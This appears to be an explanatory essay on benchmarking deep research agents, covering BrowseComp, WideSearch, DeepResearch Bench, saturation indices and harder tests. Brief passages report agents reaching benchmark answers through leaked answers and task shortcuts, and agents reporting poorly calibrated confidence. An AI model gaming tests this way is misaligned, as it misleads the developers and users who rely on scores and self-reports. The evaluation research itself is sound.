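# Testing deep research agents at the limit of their ability once standard benchmarks saturate

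## What are deep research agents, and how are they tested?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds, and returns an answer or a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Each runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An ordinary chatbot can reply from memory in one pass, but a deep research agent may send hundreds of search queries before it answers.

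Developers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When the best systems all score about the same, nobody can tell from the scores which is better, and researchers usually respond by writing harder tasks. Super Research, a 2026 benchmark, is one attempt to test agents at the limit of their ability. How much we can learn from a score on such a test depends on what the agents do and what older tests already measure.

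### One run of an agent

Researchers call a question multi-hop if answering it requires linking facts from several sources, with each fact supplying what the next search needs. One example is a question asking for the birthplace of the first woman to win the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. You have to identify her as Frances Allen before you can look up where she was born, which is Peru, New York.

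*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes a fairly simple agent, ODR+, that would handle the question in roughly the following way. The model first picks out the constraints (first, woman, Turing Award) and turns them into sub-questions. The agent submits one of these to a search engine several times, because the ranking of results shifts between attempts, and keeps the pages that come up most often. It copies only the passages that bear on the sub-question into its notes, along with the address of each source. The model then goes through all the notes so far, proposes an answer with a level of confidence, and may add new sub-questions. Once the notes contain Allen's name, the agent can search for her birthplace.

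The agent also needs a rule for stopping. ODR+ leaves the loop when the model has an answer with better than low confidence, or when it assesses further searching as pointless. It also stops when the list of sub-questions is empty or when it reaches a time or round limit. It writes its answer only after leaving the loop, with a justification drawn from the notes.

The agent does most of its work in that loop. The program that Allabadi and colleagues started from made a single query, opened the top result and answered from that page. In a 2025 trial, neither it nor two commercial systems got any of the 60 hard test questions right. ODR+, the team's modified version, got six right. The gain came from changing the procedure, although six correct answers are limited evidence.

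Writing a report requires a more elaborate system. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which several planning agents search briefly and each draft an outline. Other agents merge the drafts, look for missing questions and revise the result. Research agents then each investigate and write one section, the software joins the sections, and editing agents deal with repetition and conflicts. In *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) find the same broad stages across many systems: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report.

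Dividing the labour helps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After dozens of pages, the notes, reasoning and draft compete for that space. If the agent compresses its notes, it may lose a detail that later turns out to matter. The LongCat team add that early findings tend to steer later searches. These problems arise in long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps, so early mistakes and lost information affect everything that follows. For example, an agent that picks the wrong prizewinner in its second step can name the wrong town even if it makes no mistakes in its later searches.

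### The model and its scaffold

Much of this procedure is handled by the scaffold, the software around a language model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. The search tool, the store of notes and the time limit are all part of the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call the model and scaffold together "the system", and a benchmark score measures how well the two perform together.

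It is risky to treat such scores as measures of the model alone, as people often do. Hardy and colleagues analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark would reproduce its ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models, whose ranking should hold when the scaffold changes. Adding more tasks of the same kind would hardly reduce the uncertainty, which comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

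One remedy is to put every model in the same scaffold. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares eleven models this way, giving each a search tool, a page reader, a place to run code and at most 250 steps. This makes the comparison fair, but the absolute scores may be low because the shared scaffold lacks the memory management that many commercial agents have.

### Short answers that are hard to find

Benchmarks for these systems fall into three broad types. The best-known of the short-answer type is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. People wrote its 1,266 questions by starting with a known fact, such as the name of a television series, and collecting properties that together fit nothing else. The answer to one question is a short-lived series from the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent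 over three decades in law enforcement.

Finding the series from the clues is hard because each clue fits a great many people, and probably no page brings the clues together. Checking a candidate series is much easier, since a reader need only look at its cast. This difference makes scoring easy. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, compares the agent's short answer with the reference.

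Adding clues does not by itself make a question hard. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that an agent can often paste a list of clues into a search engine and get back a handful of candidates. BrowseComp's writers therefore had to screen their questions. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the leading models of the day failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. The finished questions are much more complex than the one about Allen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, drew them as graphs with a node for each person, thing or attribute, and counted 8.85 nodes on average.

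When a question is written backwards from its answer, that answer certainly fits the clues, but another might fit too. OpenAI dropped 21 of its original 1,287 questions because the reference answer was ambiguous or wrong.

People do badly on BrowseComp. OpenAI's human testers attempted 1,255 questions and solved 29.2% within two hours, according to *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. Of those solutions, 86.4% matched the reference answer, so the testers reached the official answer about a quarter of the time. A later group, recruited for *LiveBrowseComp* and told to spend at least two hours before giving up, solved 30%. It is unclear how much these rates reflect ability and how much patience. They are not an upper limit for machines, since OpenAI's own agent scored 51.5% at launch.

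### Filling a large table

Some research is tedious rather than puzzling. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, in which the agent must fill in a table with columns specified in the question. In one task, the agent must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells.

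A program matches the agent's rows to the reference rows by a key column, here the date, and then compares them cell by cell. Some columns require an exact match. For others, such as venue, where the same name can be spelled several ways, an LLM judge checks whether the entries match. The strictest measure is the success rate, which is the share of tables that are perfect. The F1 scores for rows and for cells are more lenient. Each combines the share of submitted rows or cells that are correct with the share of required ones that the agent found.

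The strict rule is hard to satisfy. Even an agent that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect concert table only about 7% of the time. This helps explain why the best system in September 2025 succeeded on 5.1% of tasks while scoring 57.3% on single cells. People working alone, free to use any tool, succeeded on 20% of tasks and scored 82.4% on cells, though these results come from only 20 tasks. In a larger study of the effort involved, people spent an average of 2.33 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task.

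WideSearch also shows how a scaffold can affect scores. Wong and colleagues ran seven models both as a single agent and as a team, in which a main agent split the work among helpers. Working as a team raised every model's row score, by 2.2 to 6.8 points.

The scoring assumes that the reference table is complete, and Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this for long lists. Their example is a question about radio shows hosted by KAF, a virtual singer. One annotator concluded there were none, another found a short series, and a more careful audit found several longer ones. An agent that found more than the annotators did would lose points for the extra correct entries. The objection is serious for open-ended lists but probably less so for concert dates, and Wong and colleagues chose tasks with stable, publicly checkable answers.

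### Writing a report

The third family of tests comes closest to the work people buy these agents to do. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks in 22 fields, collected from specialists with doctorates or more than five years' experience. Its mix of topics matches that of 44,019 real user requests. The agent's output is a full report, so it can't be checked word for word against a single correct answer.

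Graders usually score such reports against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. In the simplest version, described in *LifeSearch* (2026), an LLM judge marks each criterion pass or fail, and the score is the total weight of the passed criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. A report that meets criteria worth 3 points and 1 point but misses one worth 2 scores 4/6, or 67%. Writing good criteria takes work. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), experts wrote all of the more than 2,500 criteria, which cover just over 100 prompts.

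Du and colleagues hand that labour to the judge. Their report score, RACE, covers four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For each task the judge model first sets the weights of the four. In the worked example that its instructions contain, on whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, insight gets 0.35 and readability 0.15. The judge then writes detailed criteria under each heading and grades two reports against them, the agent's and a reference report that Google's agent produced in spring 2025. The final score is

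RACE = agent's points ÷ (agent's points + reference's points),

usually multiplied by 100. A score of 50 therefore means "as good as the reference", not "half right". If the judge gave the agent 10 out of 10 and the reference 8, the result would be only 55.6, so gaps of a few points can be large ones. Du and colleagues adopted the comparison because a judge that saw one report at a time tended to give everything high marks.

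A second score, FACT, evaluates citations. A judge model extracts each claim together with the web address cited for it, removes duplicates, fetches the page and checks whether it supports the claim. FACT then reports citation accuracy, which is the share of citations that support their claims, and the average number of supported citations per report. In spring 2025, Google's agent averaged more supported citations than Perplexity's (111 against 31) but had lower accuracy (81% against 90%). FACT cannot detect a false claim that was copied accurately from an unreliable page.

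### What each family leaves out

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. The question about Frances Allen shows how it can fail, since a large model may well be able to give her birthplace without searching. BrowseComp has the same problem on a larger scale. *LiveBrowseComp* found that one model without tools still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four tries. On new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days, no model reached 2% without tools. A BrowseComp score therefore reflects both search ability and memorized facts. It also doesn't measure writing ability, because no answer is longer than a short phrase.

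WideSearch has a different gap, which is that it requires little reasoning. Filling in 533 concerts takes planning and sustained work, and the test's designers describe the work as "more repetitive than cognitively complex". *AgentFugue* (2026) associates WideSearch with coverage and BrowseComp with depth. Neither test requires the agent to weigh conflicting evidence and defend a conclusion at length.

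The tasks in DeepResearch Bench have no single right answer. Du and colleagues consider a definitive standard for such questions "almost impossible", so scores depend on a judge's opinion. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), the most common fault in judging, at 63.5%, was grading on qualities that had little to do with the rubric. To check RACE, DeepResearch Bench's method for grading reports, Du and colleagues had three experts grade four agents' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. RACE agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better in 71.3% of pairs. The experts agreed with one another in 68.4%, so their judgments are a rather loose standard for correcting RACE.

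## When is a benchmark saturated?

When the best agents score near the top of a benchmark, people say that they have hit its ceiling. "Ceiling" has three meanings, and what we can learn from a score depends on which one applies.

Suppose a teacher sets a 40-question exam with two wrong answers in the answer key. A student who knows everything will score 38 out of 40, because the teacher will mark two correct answers as wrong. Researchers call this the noise ceiling, the highest score a flawless system could get given the test's errors and ambiguities. A classmate who scores 25 has reached a different kind of ceiling, the limit of his own ability. The exam shows roughly where that limit is, but it can't show the limit of the student with 38, who might have coped with a much harder paper. Super Research calls for "ceiling protocols", by which it means tests of a system's own limit.

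Noise ceilings are hard to measure because nobody has a flawless system to test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI systems to fix. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed and found that many of the automatic checks reject working code, so even a perfect programmer would lose points. For BrowseComp, the scores give a rough bound on the ceiling. The best published result now matches the reference answers on about 93% of questions. A system would rarely match a wrong reference answer unless it had seen the answer key, so probably no more than about 7% of the reference answers are wrong.

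### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". They consider a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that measurement error could explain the difference, and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

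We can learn little more about the best systems from a saturated test. A stagnated test may start to separate them again when somebody finds a better method, as older tests did when developers introduced reasoning models and gave models tools. Low scores can also rise very quickly. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores for six models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, and five of them scored 1.5% or less. Two months later, *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% for OpenAI's next model, although OpenAI had also changed two settings in the software around the model.

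This definition does not depend on human performance, because a benchmark can still distinguish between systems after one of them has beaten people. OpenAI's agent beat BrowseComp's human testers on the day the benchmark came out, but the benchmark continued to distinguish between systems for another year.

Developers often use "saturated" more loosely. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. That model has little room left to improve, but the same page lists four other models with scores between 73.2% and 87.8%. The test still separates the leading models widely, so it isn't yet saturated by the definition of Akhtar and colleagues.

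### BrowseComp from 2025 to 2026

When BrowseComp launched in April 2025, OpenAI's own agent scored 51.5%. By November, the best entry on Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a public list of results, was OpenAI's ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. Steel.dev's dated list shows GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9% in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 90.1% in April. In June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached 93.3%, according to R&D World (2026). No later score on the public lists is higher.

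Some of this rise came from longer and better-organised searches. Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.3% with several agents working together and 88.0% as a single agent. Steel.dev records that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when its scaffold condensed old notes and 78.6% when it discarded them. Developers choose the set-up that suits their own model, so a gap of one or two points between companies' scores may have little to do with the models.

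New models now barely raise the BrowseComp score. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, compared with 90.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models were 14.6 points apart on FrontierMath Tier 4. They may be about equally good at browsing. Or the questions that models still get wrong may be mostly faulty or impossibly obscure, in which case BrowseComp could not measure an improvement even if there was one.

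### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use a saturation index, from 0 to 1, to measure how close the top scores are. They compare the best system with the fifth best because most of the benchmarks they studied had results for about five to seven recent, capable models. The calculation has four steps.

The first is to estimate how far each score might be off. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its writers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error. For a score s, written as a fraction, it is

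SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ),

where n_eff is the effective number of questions. In ordinary statistics, this would simply be n, the number of questions on the test. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead, so BrowseComp's 1,266 questions count as about 35.6.

Next comes the standard error of the gap between the first system and the fifth:

SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² ).

Dividing the gap by this error gives R, which is large when the systems clearly differ and close to zero when they don't:

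R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap.

The last step converts R to the 0-to-1 scale:

saturation index = exp(−R²).

Identical scores give an index of 1. The index is 0.37 if the gap equals its standard error and 0.02 if the gap is twice its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" for values from 0.01 up to 0.3, "high" from 0.7 up to 0.9, and "very high" from 0.9.

Developers have reported their own BrowseComp scores, and public trackers have collected them. The five highest scores in November 2026, counting only each model's best set-up, were those of Claude Mythos 5 with several agents (93.3%), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which runs four agents in parallel (92.2%), Kimi K3.1 Pro (92.1%), LongCat-2.5 (91.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (91.5%). OpenAI published the two GPT scores itself, and LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* took the Kimi and LongCat scores from their developers' pages.

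The gap between the first and fifth scores on BrowseComp is 1.8 percentage points, or about 23 questions. With 35.6 effective questions, the standard errors of the two scores are 4.2 and 4.7 points, and the standard error of the gap is 6.3. R is therefore 1.8/6.3, or 0.29, and the index is 0.92, which indicates very high saturation.

If all 1,266 questions count in full, the standard error of the gap shrinks to 1.05 points, R rises to 1.71, and the index drops to 0.05, which is low saturation. The table also shows the results for single agents only, excluding the two systems that run as teams, and for Wizwand's list as it stood a year earlier.

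| Systems | First | Fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizwand's list, November 2025 | 68.9% | 47.1% | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Best set-ups, November 2026 | 93.3% | 91.5% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Single agents, November 2026 | 92.1% | 90.8% | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Both versions of the index show the leading systems' scores getting closer over the year. They give different results on whether BrowseComp is saturated now, solely because one uses a square root and the other doesn't. This difference would persist even if the scores got closer still. With a leader at 92.5% and a fifth system at 91.7%, the index would be 0.98 with the square root and 0.57 without it.

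The argument for using the square root is practical. The benchmarks in the study range from a few questions to hundreds of thousands, and if every question counted in full, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would almost never look saturated. That justifies some adjustment, but not the square root in particular. For BrowseComp, the square root makes the error about six times as large as sampling theory gives. One could defend the wider margin as a rough allowance for errors the formula omits, such as differences between scaffolds. Changing the set-up moved Claude Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points, which makes a margin of 6.3 points seem more reasonable. However, the formula also treats the two scores as independent, although all the systems answer the same questions. Comparing them question by question would usually give a smaller error.

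The labels can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues treat top models as statistically alike when the gap between them is no more than 1.96 standard errors. The gap between BrowseComp's leaders is 1.71 standard errors even with every question counted in full, yet its index of 0.05 is labelled "low saturation". It is probably safest to say that BrowseComp no longer reliably separates the top five models, without citing the exact index.

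### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports from major AI developers, then added widely cited ones and others that filled gaps in the sample. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high.

The claim that about half of all popular benchmarks are saturated is much less reliable than the index's ranking of them. When Akhtar and colleagues let every question count in full, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.92. They add that most of the changes were between neighbouring categories, although BrowseComp would fall from "very high" to "low". The index is therefore a reasonable way to find which benchmarks have more tightly bunched top scores than others.

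The team also looked for properties associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old, a weak trend that was not statistically significant. On many benchmarks, then, the top scores were already close together within two years. In a regression that combined age with the other properties, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but some of that fit may be accidental because it used many predictors and only 60 benchmarks.

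Keeping the test questions private, a common defence against models training on the answers, made no visible difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. At the overall rate, about two of those four would be saturated. If secrecy halved the rate, about one would be, and a sample of four is too small to distinguish between the two cases. The study therefore gives no good reason to stop hiding test data, though it does count against relying on secrecy alone.

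The comparison of answer formats had more data, with 28 benchmarks in closed formats such as multiple choice and 31 open-ended ones, and it showed no meaningful difference in saturation. Asking agents for long reports instead of short answers may therefore not keep a benchmark useful for longer. But the error formula suits scores that average right and wrong answers, and Akhtar and colleagues say that scores from a judge need their own error estimate.

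Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as one that had resisted saturation despite long exposure, though that may no longer be true. In September 2026, OpenAI listed scores for five models on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, all between 97.5% and 98.5%. Expert writing may delay saturation somewhat, but the evidence is tentative because the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average.

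The regression's other consistent predictor was size, with larger test sets having lower saturation. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests partly on this basis. But the formula for the index includes the number of questions, so a long test will tend to look less saturated than a short one even if the systems' scores are identical. For example, scores of 93.3% and 91.5% give an index of 0.98 with 100 questions and 0.48 with 100,000.

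The recommendation to build larger tests is still sound, even without the survey of benchmarks, because more questions reduce sampling error and let a test detect smaller differences. But the correlation can't show that building a large test keeps the leading systems distinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues removed size from the formula by treating every test as if it had one question. The resulting ranking still correlated at 0.88 with their standard version, so size accounts for only part of the ordering.

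A more serious problem is that the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The second condition in the definition requires scores near the highest the benchmark allows. Since nobody knows the noise ceiling for most tests, Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. The leader therefore always meets the condition, whether it scored 93% or 32%.

On a hypothetical test as long as BrowseComp, the best system scores 31.8% and the fifth scores 30.0%. The gap is again 1.8 points, but the index is 0.97, higher than BrowseComp's 0.92, because standard errors are larger for scores nearer the middle of the scale. Yet systems clearly still have plenty of room to improve on this test. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task. Some of the 29 benchmarks in their headline count of "saturated" benchmarks may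 therefore only be stagnated. The index is best read alongside the scores themselves and, where possible, an estimate of how many reference answers are wrong.

### What a high score may mean

If a saturated benchmark is valid and the top-scoring systems can do the task reliably, they have mastered it and researchers can move on. Claude Mythos 5 gained 5.3 points on BrowseComp from working as a team, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real skill. Extra searching would add little if agents were mostly recalling answers from memory.

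A model can master one test and still do badly on others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, a mathematics test that the leading developers no longer report because it is widely seen as saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 11.2% with tools, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. Someone who saw only the MATH-500 score might have thought the model was close to the frontier.

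A high score can also come from tuning to the test. Developers know what BrowseComp questions look like and can train models on similar ones or build scaffolds around the format. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that this repeated optimisation explains why scores bunch up over time, though their data can't establish the cause. One entry on Steel.dev's list is consistent with this. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took a fairly small open model, with 27 billion parameters, and trained it further for research tasks. It scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, almost level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. The small model's scaffold allows up to 1,500 turns, so persistence may explain part of the result. The specialised training may also have taught it search skills that are useful well beyond BrowseComp. Results on differently built tasks would be needed to tell whether it did.

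Leaked answers can also inflate scores. In March 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 slightly lowered the model's best single-agent BrowseComp score, from 83.97% to 83.73%, because an improved check had found three more answers that the model reached in an unintended way. When several agents worked together, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still got eight right, so a system that used a leaked answer could sometimes have found it without the leak.

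Even a small correction can matter when the leaders are this close, since the second and third systems were about one question apart in November 2026. Checking what an agent does during its search also can't rule out that the model learned the answer in training. That is probably the larger problem for BrowseComp, because *LiveBrowseComp* found that a model without tools could answer many of the questions.

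## Why build a harder test, and what are the alternatives?

*Super Research* (2026) takes the idea of a harder test a long way, with 300 tasks that involve more than 100 retrieval steps and 1,000 web pages. Its designers concede that such complex questions may be rare in everyday use, but they defend the benchmark as a "frontier stress test". The case for a ceiling-level test, one built to push systems to the limit of what they can do, seems to rest on four premises:

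1. The best systems tie on the old test.
2. The tie hides real differences between them.
3. Harder tasks reveal those differences.
4. Some weaknesses appear only under heavy load.

The last premise would justify a harder test even if nobody had tied on the old one.

### What a tie may hide

There is good evidence that the best systems tie. The five highest BrowseComp scores are within 1.8 points of each other. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined three leaderboards for agents that fix software, work from a command line or operate a desktop computer, and found that none of them reliably separated any top-ten agent from the next one down.

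But agents can tie even when the tasks haven't become too easy. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, the top ten agents each solve 76–80% of the tasks. Together they solve 91%, so each agent fails many tasks that another solves.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether models with tied benchmark scores still differ in capability. To simulate a saturated test, the researchers selected questions from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks that the three best models of the previous six months had all solved. An LLM judge then compared how newer and older models had solved these questions, seeing only transcripts that ended in a correct answer. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each newer model would do on the harder questions, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a prediction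 from the tied scores alone.

Every answer the judge saw was correct, so it must have used something about how the models worked. The improvement was measured against a weak baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. A forecast that added half a year of normal progress would probably have beaten that baseline too. The improvement was also statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity.

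Reading transcripts could be an alternative to writing harder tests, but it still requires some harder questions, because the team had to calibrate the judge with older models' results on them. The method also failed on a new kind of model. The judge badly underestimated the first reasoning models, in early 2025, so its error in mathematics was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period.

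### Matching difficulty to ability

Harder tasks reveal differences only if some systems pass them and others fail. Item response theory, a branch of statistics used in designing exams, makes this precise. In its simplest version, a system with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. The information that one pass/fail result gives about θ is

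information = p(1 − p).

A small increase in ability raises p at the rate p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single result. Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance, so it equals p(1 − p).

A test measures ability most precisely when a system scores near 50%. Random error is largest there, but the score also changes most when ability changes, and this more than offsets the error. The table shows how the score changes when θ rises by 0.5, and how many tasks it takes to learn as much as from 100 tasks that a system passes half the time.

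| Success rate | Information per task | Success rate if θ rises by 0.5 | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 62.2% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 93.7% | 278 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 8.0% | 526 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.8% | about 5,000 |

A test that everyone fails gives us as little information as one that everyone passes. Researchers call this loss of information at the bottom of the scale a floor effect. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) provides an example. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% and Icecuber, a program from a 2020 competition, scored 17.0%. On the harder successor they scored 3.0% and 1.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 36 points to 1.4. The designers generally don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, since a few accidental pattern matches can produce them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the next test in the series, listed four leading models at launch with scores from 0.10%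 to 0.50%, all well below that threshold.

The formula applies to single tasks, not to the average score. If a system always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half, it scores 50%, but no single task provides much information about its exact ability. A test with a range of difficulties is usually safer than one with only extremely hard tasks, especially when nobody knows how good next year's systems will be.

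Even a well-chosen harder test may not separate the leading models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several accounts. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on the earlier OSWorld, completed 20.6% of the new tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The difference is about eight tasks. With so few tasks, its standard error is about five percentage points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the result doesn't establish which model is better, though it does show that both have much room to improve.

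Deep research agents have also had similarly low scores on a hard test. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded 210 reports that three agents wrote for 70 consulting tasks. Only 13–16% of each agent's reports were acceptable, a range too narrow to separate the agents. More detailed scores did show differences. Claude averaged 65.0 on tasks that reward extended reasoning but only 12.8 on those that demand a strict structure, where Gemini scored 68.0. However, these scores didn't identify a single best agent, because the agent based on o3 had the highest average while Gemini won the most head-to-head comparisons.

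### Weaknesses that appear only under load

OSWorld 2.0 can also reveal weaknesses that short tasks miss. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that should take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task.

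A constant risk of error would produce much the same pattern as this apparent breakdown under load. Suppose an agent has a 22% chance of working for 45 minutes without a fatal mistake, and the risk per minute never changes. Its chance of working for 163 minutes without one is then 0.22^(163/45), or about 0.4%.

Agents need to be tested on long tasks because estimates extrapolated from short ones can be badly wrong. A model that passes 83% of the original OSWorld's two-minute tasks should, at the same risk of failure per minute, complete under 2% of 45-minute tasks. The real figure was above 20%. Perhaps many of the failures on short tasks came from faulty or unusual tasks rather than from a steady risk of error.

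The kinds of mistakes agents make are better evidence than their completion rates. On OSWorld 2.0, agents dropped constraints from their instructions, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing errors. Testing for some of these mistakes doesn't require a long task, since a designer could put an unexpected email into a ten-minute one. But forgetting an early instruction after hundreds of steps is probably the best example of a weakness that only a heavy load exposes.

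### Keeping the old test

The main alternative to building a harder test is to examine the old one more closely. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce a result from a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. They reviewed records of what agents had done and found 15 tasks with errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and 20 with shortcuts, such as an existing file from which an agent could read the answer without running the code. These faults had been hard to notice earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

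The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39. The top agents were still almost tied, with the best scoring 100% and the next few scoring 97.4%, a difference of one task.

The test could measure more than accuracy, though. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 51.3% in another called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent, so a bad scaffold alone doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.4 read its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. When agents fell back on pictures after abandoning the original code, they were right only about half the time.

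Agents with the same score also differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% of GPT-5.4 at its high setting for about 60% less money.

Nadgir and colleagues then ran five agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check. All five agents ran OpenAI models in the same scaffold, and other systems' confidence may be more accurate.

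To see whether the high scores carried over to new fields, the team wrote another 19 tasks, mainly in engineering and physics. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%, and the top five were again statistically tied. The tie means little with so few tasks, because under the square-root rule the team borrowed from Akhtar and colleagues, an agent scoring 54% would count as tied with a perfect one. The high scores are more convincing, although all twelve agents used Codex CLI.

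A small randomised trial measured how much time an agent saved researchers, which no accuracy score can measure. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, making 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without. The attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of those attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with an agent did. But the participants had helped write the study and knew when they had help, and nobody independently checked whether the reproduced results were correct.

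### Changing how the answers are scored

Dong and colleagues also keep the old tasks, but they attribute much of the saturation to pass/fail scoring. They re-scored existing runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate faults.

A pass or fail grade is a crude measurement, and often a wrong one. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter checks rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's passing solutions. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The stricter checks reduced the number of agents statistically tied for first place from 23 of the top 30 to five, but still couldn't rank neighbouring agents reliably.

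The other fault is that pass/fail scoring gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution is always possible. Its own score, based on contest performance, divides the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues marked the same runs only by whether they matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

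They propose a graded score instead. If J is the quantity that matters, such as speed, the score is

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

where J_base is a simple baseline and J_ref is an expert's result. It can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, and an invalid solution scores 0. For example, suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast as the baseline. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. A pass mark set at the expert's level would treat the last two as equal.

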